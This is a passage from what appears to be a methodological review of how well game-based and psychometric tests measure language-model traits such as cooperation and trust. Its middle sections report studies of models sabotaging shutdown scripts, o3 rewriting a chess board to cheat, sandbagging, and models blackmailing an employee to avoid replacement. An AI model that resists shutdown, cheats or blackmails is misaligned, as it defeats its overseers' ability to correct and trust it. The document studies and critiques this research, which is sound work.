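| Snowdrift | 13% | 34% | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% | 34% | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

We can divide the variation in each model's eight rates between payoffs and story. The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the eight rates and their average. To find the story's part, we replace each rate with the average for its story and repeat the calculation. GPT-3.5 averaged 14% in the business story and 36% in the friends story, each about 0.107 from its overall average, so the story's part is 8 × 0.107² = 0.092, or 87% of the total of 0.106. We calculate the payoffs' part in the same way, using the average for each game. The rest comes from the combination of the two, because the story can matter more in some games than in others.

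| Model | Payoffs | Story | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 41% | 29% |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 58% | 16% |

These shares show which cause mattered more, but they don't measure how far behaviour moved. The story has its largest share for GPT-3.5, yet it changed that model's average cooperation by only 21 percentage points, compared with 54 for GPT-4 and 56 for Llama 2. GPT-4 has a large combination share because it responded strongly to payoffs in the business story and hardly at all in the friends story. A researcher would have called GPT-4 cooperative after using only the friends story, or strategic after using only the business story.

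The shares also depend on which stories the researchers include. Across all five stories, Lorè and Heydari found that payoffs were on average about three times as important as stories for GPT-4. The friends story had by far the strongest effect, so it influences the shares more when only two stories are included. Publishing the rate for every combination lets readers see this.

A more serious problem with the friends story is that it changed the model's goal as well as the setting, although the points stayed the same. The business prompt instructed the model to seek the largest profit for its firm, while the friends prompt instructed it to choose what was best for the friendship and fitted its personal values. GPT-4 may have cooperated with its friend because the prompt more or less instructed it to. A cleaner design would repeat the goal word for word in every story.

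Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of wordings in seven economic games, including the trust game. They fitted a statistical model to a language model's choices under some wordings, using the payoffs as predictors, and then used it to predict the language model's choices under a new wording. If only the payoffs affected those choices, this statistical model should predict them as well as one fitted directly to the new wording, but it often did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was more consistent than the other language models tested, but most of those were small.

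Changing the story around a game does not always change how agents play it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents contributed an average of 18.79 out of 20 tokens to a common fund when the game was presented as a "community project", compared with 18.71 in the original version. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the researchers ran the story version once and the original five times.

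### Famous games

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that seeing such games in training may influence models in ways that do not carry over to less familiar situations. Lorè and Heydari's prompts made the games easy to recognize because they labeled the two choices C and D, the standard abbreviations. When asked to explain its choice in a Stag Hunt, GPT-4 described the game as "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma". It still chose C, so the mistaken label did not determine its answer. But it never cooperated in the business version of Snowdrift, just as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as we would expect if it had confused the two games.

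More recent evidence from *GT-HarmBench* (2026) is open to the same doubt. Across 14 models, adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios raised the share of choices that matched the self-interested equilibrium by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that was best for everyone by 10.6. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, the models made the equilibrium choice, defecting, 91% of the time on average. *GT-HarmBench* explains that visible payoffs encourage self-interested reasoning, but they also make the game easier to recognise, and the textbook answer is to defect.

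Researchers can separate these explanations by disguising the game and then changing its solution. Suppose the choices are "amber" and "teal". Both players get 47 points if they choose amber and 38 if they choose teal. If they choose differently, the one who chose teal gets 62 and the other gets 31. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player earns more by choosing teal, whatever the other player does. The researchers then swap 62 with 47 and 38 with 31, and change nothing else. Now a player earns more by choosing amber, whatever the other player does. An agent that works from the payoffs to maximise its points will switch to amber, while one that has recognised a Prisoner's Dilemma from the layout may stay with teal.

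Testing with one set of unfamiliar numbers is not enough, because the choice of numbers can itself affect behavior. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same constant, which leaves the incentives unchanged, changed cooperation by up to 0.636 on a 0-to-1 scale. Some models cooperated more and others less. The study covers only five models and one repeated game, but an effect that large could easily hide a difference between two agents.

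### Misunderstanding and strategic incompetence

GPT-3.5 chose D in 81% of its business-story runs of the Prisoner's Delight, although C would have earned more for both players. Lorè and Heydari suggest that the model may be spiteful or just unsophisticated. When they asked it to explain a choice of D in this game, it wrote that 2 points was higher than 3. This answer came from a separate run, because the main experiment allowed only a one-letter answer, but an arithmetic mistake is still a simpler explanation than spite.

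Comprehension questions can catch such mistakes before the test begins. Researchers can ask what the agent would earn if it chose C and its partner chose D, what the partner would earn, and which choice would earn the agent the most for each choice the partner could make. They should ask these questions in a separate copy of the session, as with questions about a partner's reliability. If some agents fail, it is better to report their results separately than to drop them, because dropping them changes which agents the score describes.

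Swapping roles is another check. An agent that understands the investment game should be able to work out both players' earnings whether it plays the trustor or the trustee. In a symmetric game, it should also make the same choice whichever firm's chief executive it plays. If its choice changes, it is reacting to the name or position of its role.

An agent that misunderstands a game can also appear to behave well. Strategic incompetence is the inability to pursue a goal effectively, and it can produce cooperation that does not show what the agent would do if it could pursue the goal. Suppose an agent cooperates in half of its Prisoner's Dilemma games. Researchers can tell it to earn as many points for itself as it can and run the games again. If it now almost never cooperates, it was able to defect before and often did not. If it still cooperates half the time, it may be choosing more or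 less at random, and a more capable successor might defect every time.

The final check is to add a game in which self-interest favours cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Delight. In the business story, GPT-4 cooperated 0% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100% in the Prisoner's Delight, as a competent profit-seeker would. GPT-3.5 cooperated 9% and 19% of the time, respectively. Its low rate in the Prisoner's Delight shows that it was not pursuing profit effectively in either game, although it would look nearly as competent as GPT-4 from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

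### Overfishing in GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether groups of language models could share a resource without destroying it. In one version of their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and 8 of the 13 models in the main results never did.

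Greed alone does not explain these failures, because a greedy agent that understood how the lake works would not empty it. Five agents that take everything in the first month get 20 tons each, but they would get 120 tons each over the year if each took 10 tons a month.

Piatti and colleagues therefore tested the models on related skills, using 150 generated problems per skill that work much like comprehension questions. Accuracy on the basic rules accounted for 69% of the variation in survival time between models. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch without a group accounted for 92%, though no model chose one more than 30% of the time. These correlations do not prove that misunderstanding caused the collapses, because more capable models may do better at both the problems and the simulation for other reasons. But they do make a low survival rate poor evidence of an uncooperative disposition.

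GovSim also presents the same mathematical problem as a story about sheep on a pasture and as one about factories that pollute a river. The models did better in the version about fishing in a lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier to reason about because it involves one quantity, while the pasture involves both grass and sheep. If so, comprehension partly explains the difference in performance between the stories.

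Two changes to the simulation help explain the failures, but neither isolates a single cause. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by 22% among the four models with the best survival rates. Talking may have helped the agents reach agreements, or it may have let those that had worked out the sustainable limit tell the others. Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory to encourage it to ask "What if everybody does that?", and average survival rose by four months. But the sentence gave the sustainable limit as a number and said that the resource would shrink if everyone took more, so it supplied the answer to a calculation as well as a moral principle. Researchers could separate the two by giving some agents only the number and others only the question.

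### Models that resisted shutdown

Unclear instructions are also central to a dispute about AI safety. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script so they could continue. One possible explanation is a drive to survive.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, pointed out that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and no clear rule about which came first. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

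| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown without advance instructions | 7% |
| Instruction beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so Gemini's 93% failure rate in the first row is not its rate of sabotage.

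The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the task as during it. The third row is weaker evidence, because a firm order could override an existing drive. The threat of replacement does not rule this out, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported it only with the clearest instructions. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would make a weak drive easier to detect. They accept that a mild preference for survival is possible, and conclude that this environment is too noisy to measure one.

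Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment and found it less effective than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's larger study with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, confirms that the clarity of the instruction matters. It also reports that some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete their task.

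The two sides therefore disagree less about the cause than about its importance. Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour that worries them, whether or not the model cares about surviving. The reply was that a goal users can override with a clear instruction is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task. Palisade's experiments are good evidence for the construct "obstructs shutdown that interferes with a task" but poor evidence for a survival drive.

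### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that people do not want it to have. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many researchers thought she was combining words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that his longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange.

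Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming also rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions and hypotheses, and describe results in terms of intentions that the evidence does not establish. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The models may simply have been obeying. In another, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although a model may just play badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's claim about o3, however, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

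They also suggest a control that varies the incentives and the story separately. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown result looks alarming only because of its cover story. The same control would help with an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed an employee who planned to replace them. Most did so even without an assigned goal, so unclear task instructions cannot explain the blackmail. Anthropic thought the cause might be a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the set-up.

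Parts of this critique have good replies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are often unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but maintains that they still point to worrying behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI abilities change much faster than those of apes, so waiting for every control has a drawback. Some claims also need fewer controls than others. One clear failure disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules, and a sufficiently elaborate deception shows that a model can deceive. Neither shows how often the model would break rules or deceive unprompted, so the critique is strongest against claims about propensity.

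The objection to describing models as having intentions is less convincing as a general rule, because nobody can define strategic deception without referring to what the deceiver believes. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such terms are sometimes reasonable. Their requirement is more about evidence than vocabulary, since they want researchers to show that a model represented the truth while stating something false.

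### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

An agent's written reasoning is a possible source of that evidence. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models and 50 people play 24 games, and scored their actions, their messages and the reasons they gave for each decision. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the reasons on features such as motive and attention to what other players might do. The aim was to detect, for example, an agent that cooperates for several rounds in order to exploit its partner later, because until then its cooperation rate would match a sincere cooperator's.

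In the games with hidden information, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 94 out of 100 for reasoning but only 58 for communication, while people scored about 78 and 85. Xie, Shi and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length tend to "overthink" and "undercommunicate". The judge may also give higher scores to the long, explicit explanations that such models write, although the study reports that its main conclusions held when the judge was changed.

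A harder problem is that a model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models given a hint about the right answer often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Xie, Shi and colleagues accept the objection and say that they measure the quality of stated reasoning, not whether it matches the computation behind the choice. They add that contradictions between stated reasoning and choice are still useful, since a model that promises to cooperate and then defects deserves attention whatever its real reasons were.

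Written reasoning is more useful if researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing whatever it mentions. GPT-4's explanation for cooperating with a friend cited, among other reasons, the friendship's value beyond that one game. If it cooperated just as often with a stranger under the same payoffs and stated goal, friendship would not explain the cooperation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used this method with Gemini. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish its task or save its progress. The resistance stopped when they rewrote the instructions to remove that concern.

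## Comparing the testbed with other measures

Researchers can test a trust game on its own by changing its wording. They can also compare its scores with other measures of trust, to check convergent validity, and with measures of generosity, to check discriminant validity.

### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, combined both checks in one table of correlations, with several traits each measured by several methods. They regarded every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Two questionnaires can correlate because some people tick "agree" whatever the question, so a strong correlation between them is weak evidence of a shared trait. They therefore placed reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between nearly identical methods (reliability) to agreement between very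 different methods (evidence of validity).

Suppose researchers measure trust and generosity in a large group of language models. In the games, the trust score is the amount sent in the investment game, and the generosity score is the amount sent when nothing can come back. The researchers also ask each model questions about how it treats strangers. The results, which are invented, might be:

| | Trust, game | Generosity, game | Trust, questions | Generosity, questions |
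|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, game | (0.90) | | | |
| Generosity, game | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Trust, questions | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Generosity, questions | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities. The convergent evidence is the correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait, which is 0.55 for trust and 0.50 for generosity. Both should be well above zero and above 0.15 and 0.10, the correlations between measures that share neither a trait nor a method.

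It is harder for the same-trait correlations to exceed 0.35 and 0.30, which are the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. If the two games had correlated at 0.70, a model's trust score would have depended more on how it plays games in general than on anything specific to trust. Campbell and Fiske also expected the traits to be related in the same pattern whatever the method. If trust correlates more strongly with generosity than with risk-taking in the games, it should do so in the questions too. Checking this takes at least three traits.

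Many real tests fail when compared with other measures. In data from the 1930s, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same traits. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no sign that the test measured a separate ability.

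Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and looked at which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format (such as multiple choice or marking by another language model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. If a testbed and the test its designers compare it with both use a language model as a judge, some of their agreement may come from the judge.

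### A matrix from people

For *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (2018), McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues collected this kind of data from 276 people, most of them students. Each person played six rounds as the trustor in the investment game and six as the giver in the dictator game, and filled in questionnaires about their own trust and altruism.

| | Trust, game | Altruism, game | Trust, questions | Altruism, questions |
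|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, game | (0.95) | | | |
| Altruism, game | 0.54 | (0.91) | | |
| Trust, questions | 0.10 | 0.14 | (0.83) | |
| Altruism, questions | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.29 | (0.88) |

Results from the two games correlated with each other but hardly at all with answers to the questions. For the same trait, the correlations between the games and the questions were 0.10 and 0.04, no higher than those between measures with nothing in common. Measurement error is a poor explanation for these low correlations because they already account for it.

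People may describe themselves flatteringly in questionnaires, but McAuliffe and colleagues also sent the questionnaires to participants' friends and relatives. Participants' own answers correlated with these reports at 0.30 for trust and 0.30 for altruism. When one trait in the participants' answers was compared with the other trait in the reports, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.09. The questionnaires therefore did fairly well by Campbell and Fiske's standards, at least when compared with each other. The amount people sent as trustors correlated at only 0.03 with how trusting their friends and relatives thought they were.

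The correlation of 0.54 between the games may arise either because generosity affects behavior in both, as Cox's experiment suggests, or because people respond in a particular way to free money and anonymous strangers.

### Three measures of trust between language models

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. One copy of a model acted as the trustor and another copy as the trustee. Buyl and colleagues tried to build trust in three ways:

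- Small talk: the trustee chatted with the trustor for three exchanges, following one of eight sets of instructions, such as to use humour or offer compliments.
- A scripted past: the trustor received one of six ready-made conversations, such as two partners planning a podcast, as if it had taken part.
- Instructions to the trustor: one of five prompts described its partner, for example as a trusted confidant. Buyl and colleagues tried each prompt with and without small talk.

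They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists developed for couples, with questions about dependability, faith and predictability. The second was a set of 12 decisions about money, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. The third was a persuasion test in which the trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer to 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of political figures. The score was how often the trustor changed its answer. The trustee used the same argument for a given question in every condition, so better arguments could not explain a higher score.

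Compared with a fresh conversation, the effects were:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Much more faith | More faith and predictability, less dependability | Hardly any change |
| Money decisions | Little change | Mostly larger amounts | Little change at low stakes, smaller amounts at higher stakes |
| Persuasion | More changes of answer | More changes of answer | More changes of answer, especially after small talk |

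Buyl and colleagues then found that the three parts of the questionnaire correlated strongly with one another, as did the three budgets and the two persuasion tasks. Correlations between the questionnaire, the money decisions and persuasion ranged from low to strongly negative. For example, combining small talk with instructions to the trustor raised scores the most on persuasion but the least on the money decisions.

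### What the disagreement could mean

One explanation is that some of the measures are poor. The questionnaire includes an item on whether the partner has proven faithful. A model that has just met its partner has no evidence about this, so a neutral answer may be the sensible one. Only two of the 12 money decisions resemble the investment game. Two others involve giving a plain gift and sharing a windfall, so those two measure generosity. One of the trustor's prompts also describes it as "open to persuasion", so the trustor may change its answer because it is following the prompt. Following the prompt can't explain the whole persuasion result, because small talk had the same effect without such a prompt.

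The high agreement within each type of measure does not rule this out. The three budgets use the same 12 questions with different amounts of money, so their agreement is much closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

Another possibility is that the measures capture different constructs. Lending a partner money and believing its arguments are different ways of relying on it, and people often do one without the other. That would explain low correlations but not strongly negative ones. To produce those, some conditions must have raised one measure while lowering a second, or at least while raising the second measure much less than other conditions did.

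Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers reflect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell others what they want to hear. The trustee itself asked the questions, including whether the trustor felt secure "because you know I will never let you down". Researchers could check this by having a neutral third party ask the questions in private. Sycophancy is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. A sycophantic model would also accept its partner's arguments and hand over money, so the three measures should rise together.

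Buyl and colleagues averaged the three models' scores in each of 24 conditions and correlated the measures over those conditions. This only tests whether conditions that raise one measure also raise another, not whether models that score high on one measure also score high on another. These two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose three models report trust of 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 and send 20%, 50% and 80% of their money. Small talk raises every model's reported trust by 10 points and lowers the share it sends by 10 percentage points, while a scripted past does the opposite. The two measures then rank the models identically in every condition, yet their correlation over conditions is −1.

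The 24 conditions are not independent either. They fall into four groups (small talk, scripts, prompts with small talk, and prompts without it), and differences between these groups may account for much of each correlation. The experiment is good evidence that a questionnaire does not identify which conditions make a model easier to persuade, but it doesn't show which measure, if any, comes closest to measuring trust.

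*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models, but not on trust. The 25 models rated themselves on traits such as caution, deference and wordiness, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The self-ratings were very consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09.

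Contreras also used language models as judges. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. This difference was found in 25 models and is one of several comparisons, so it may not hold up, but we would expect it if language models share ideas about what a responsive answer looks like.

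### What a latent factor adds

A matrix with dozens of measures is hard to read by eye. Latent factor models summarise it by supposing that a few unobserved causes produce the correlations. With a single factor F, the score on measure i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + uᵢ,

where the loading λᵢ is the strength of the connection between the measure and the factor, and uᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including noise. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the measures share nothing but F, any two of them correlate at λᵢλⱼ. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56.

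The model can turn out to be wrong, which is its main advantage over looking for high correlations. Four measures have six correlations, which we can divide into three pairs so that each pair covers all four measures. With one factor, the product of each pair is λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, so all three products should be equal. For the two matrices above they are:

| Pair of correlations | Invented models | People |
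|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different method | 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 | 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004 |
| Same method, different trait | 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 | 0.54 × 0.29 = 0.157 |
| Nothing shared | 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007 |

A single factor fits neither matrix. Traits dominate the invented data, and methods dominate the real data.

McAuliffe and colleagues used a more elaborate model for the games, which added a third kind of decision, how much people returned as trustees. A model with one factor fitted badly, but a model with a factor for each kind of decision fitted well, and its three factors correlated at 0.53 to 0.63. They then divided the scores into a general factor, shared by all three kinds of decision, and parts specific to the trustor's decision and the dictator game. The general factor correlated at about 0.2 with both self-reported and friend-reported trust. Averaging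 over games therefore revealed a modest connection that the trustor's decisions alone did not show.

This is some evidence of a broad tendency to cooperate, but it counts against using the trustor's decision to measure trust in particular. Once the general factor was in the model, the part specific to that decision predicted neither kind of trust report. The general factor's correlations with the two trust reports also fell to 0.00 and 0.04 when 200 of the participants came back and played again. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people had learned that being generous in the laboratory does not improve their reputation. A language model trained on descriptions of thousands of such games might behave more like the returning players than the newcomers.

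*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes building Campbell and Fiske's table from corrected correlations from the start, using correlations between latent variables instead of between raw scores.

### Factors from individual questions

Item response theory applies the same idea to single questions. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use, the probability that a model passes a question is

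P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 88% of the time when a = 2 but only 62% when a = 0.5. In a testbed, each scenario could serve as a question. Scenarios with a discrimination near zero contribute little except noise.

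Ai2, a research institute, extended this to several abilities at once with *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, which estimates how much each question depends on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what any benchmark was for. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. The method can also detect when questions in a single benchmark depend on different abilities. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and most of its questions aligned with safety, but its requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, aligned with it much less.

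The number of dimensions an analysis finds depends on which tests go into it. Ai2 used six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. In a testbed with five cooperation games and one trust game, a factor analysis would probably not find a separate factor for trust.

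The calculations also don't show what the factors represent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that one dimension is not enough for HarmBench, but that the analysis cannot identify which constructs the additional dimensions represent. Researchers have to infer this from the questions and then check it with the kinds of control described in earlier sections.

### General ability behind the correlations

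Language models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so two tests can agree even if they have only general capability in common. According to Desai and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ's accuracy score followed those on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks, and Ai2 reached a similar conclusion with its own method. Better reasoning can also lower a safety score. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone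 build weapons, models that reason better get lower safety scores because they know more.

The same could happen with trust. A more capable model may send more money because it understands that the experimenter triples it, and may do better on a separate test of recognising reliable partners because it reads the records more carefully. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.60 with each other, and at 0.80 and 0.70 with general ability. The correlation that remains among models of equal ability is

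(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.09.

Almost all the apparent agreement came from general ability, but adjusting for general ability is not always right. If the construct is the capability to recognise reliable partners, good reasoning is probably part of it, and the adjustment would remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure. The case for adjusting is much stronger when the claim is about a propensity, such as leaving work unmonitored.

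Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor models have a related weakness. Larger language models do better on most tasks, so the biggest factor often represents the number of parameters in the model. Psychologists did not face this problem because people have no parameter count. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the model allows for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws, which forecast performance from size but ignore measurement error.

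### Few models and noisy scores

All these methods need many test-takers, and researchers rarely have many language models. With ten independent models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.82, which is too wide to show whether the true correlation is positive or negative. The problem is worse when the models are related. Suppose five of the ten come from one company and five from another, and the first company's models are both more trusting and wordier. Trust and wordiness will then correlate strongly across the ten models, although the evidence is really a single difference between two companies.

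Desai and colleagues handle this by calculating their uncertainty over families of models instead of individual ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes another remedy, choosing models so that no two have very similar patterns of right and wrong answers. Among its 114 models, no two patterns correlate at 0.8 or more.

Unreliable scores cause the opposite error, because noise makes correlations smaller. The relation is

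observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose true scores on a trust game and a delegation task correlate at 0.80, but the tests have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.50. The observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √0.30, or 0.44, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the tests measure different things. Reliability here means how consistently each test measures differences between models. If every model sends between $5.90 and $6.10 in the trust game, even precise averages may not rank the models consistently.

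Contreras shows both the use and the limits of correcting for unreliable ratings. The reliability of the human ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62, so even perfect self-descriptions could have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78 at most. For wordiness, the correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the observed correlation was −0.14, so noise cannot explain the lack of strong agreement. The correction also magnifies the uncertainty. The interval for wordiness was −0.18 to 0.70, and stretching it by the same factor gives about −0.32 to 1.24, although no correlation can exceed 1. Collecting more ratings of each model would reduce the noise, but narrowing the interval much would require testing more unrelated models.

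## Checking that behaviour carries over outside the simulation

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. It is separate from whether the test isolates its construct. Researchers might show with a full set of controls that an agent hands over tokens because it expects a return, without knowing whether that agent will check a real supplier's invoices. Agreement with other tests does not establish predictive validity either, because all of the tests may be equally far from real use.

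To measure predictive validity, researchers need results for the same agents from inside and outside the test. This is easiest in robotics, where the same control program can run in a simulator and on a real machine.

### Measuring the gap with robots

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room in 3D, built a copy of it in a simulator called Habitat, and ran nine navigation programs on the same routes in both. If program i has success rate sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, their measure is the ordinary correlation between the two:

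SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²).

With the simulator set up much as it had been for a public contest in 2019, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. Some had learned to cut corners by sliding along walls in the simulator, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings. The best one differed from the contest's only in having sliding turned off, and it raised the correlation to 0.844. Turning sliding off matches how the real robot behaves, but they chose that setting using the same room and programs, so a new room would be a fairer test.

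Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER and a second measure. They point out that a correlation penalises a simulator that ranks policies correctly but not in a straight line, and that it can change a lot by chance when the policies perform similarly. Rank correlations have another weakness, which is that they treat a mix-up between two nearly equal policies as seriously as one between a good policy and a bad one. The new measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), weights each mistake by the real difference in performance:

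violation(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

Suppose two simulators test the same five policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Simulator 1 reverses B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.05. The worst violation is 0.05 for each of those two policies and 0 for the other three, so the MMRV is 0.10/5 = 0.02. Simulator 2 reverses A and B, which differ by 0.30, so its MMRV is 0.60/5 = 0.12. A developer who relied on Simulator 2 would pick a policy that succeeds 30 percentage points less often than the best one. The rank correlation is 0.90 for both simulators, but the SRCC is 0.95 for Simulator 1 and 0.68 for Simulator 2.

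Neither measure shows whether simulated success rates match real ones. Simulator 1 overestimates every policy by 10 to 25 points, so it is useful for choosing between policies but not for forecasting how often a robot will succeed. MMRV also does not account for the size of the difference the simulator reports. In one comparison in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), two policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on a real robot, but 37.5% and 73.75% of the time in simulation. The MMRV for that pair is only 0.05, yet a developer would have concluded from the simulation that the second policy was about twice as good.

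### How well robot simulators predict

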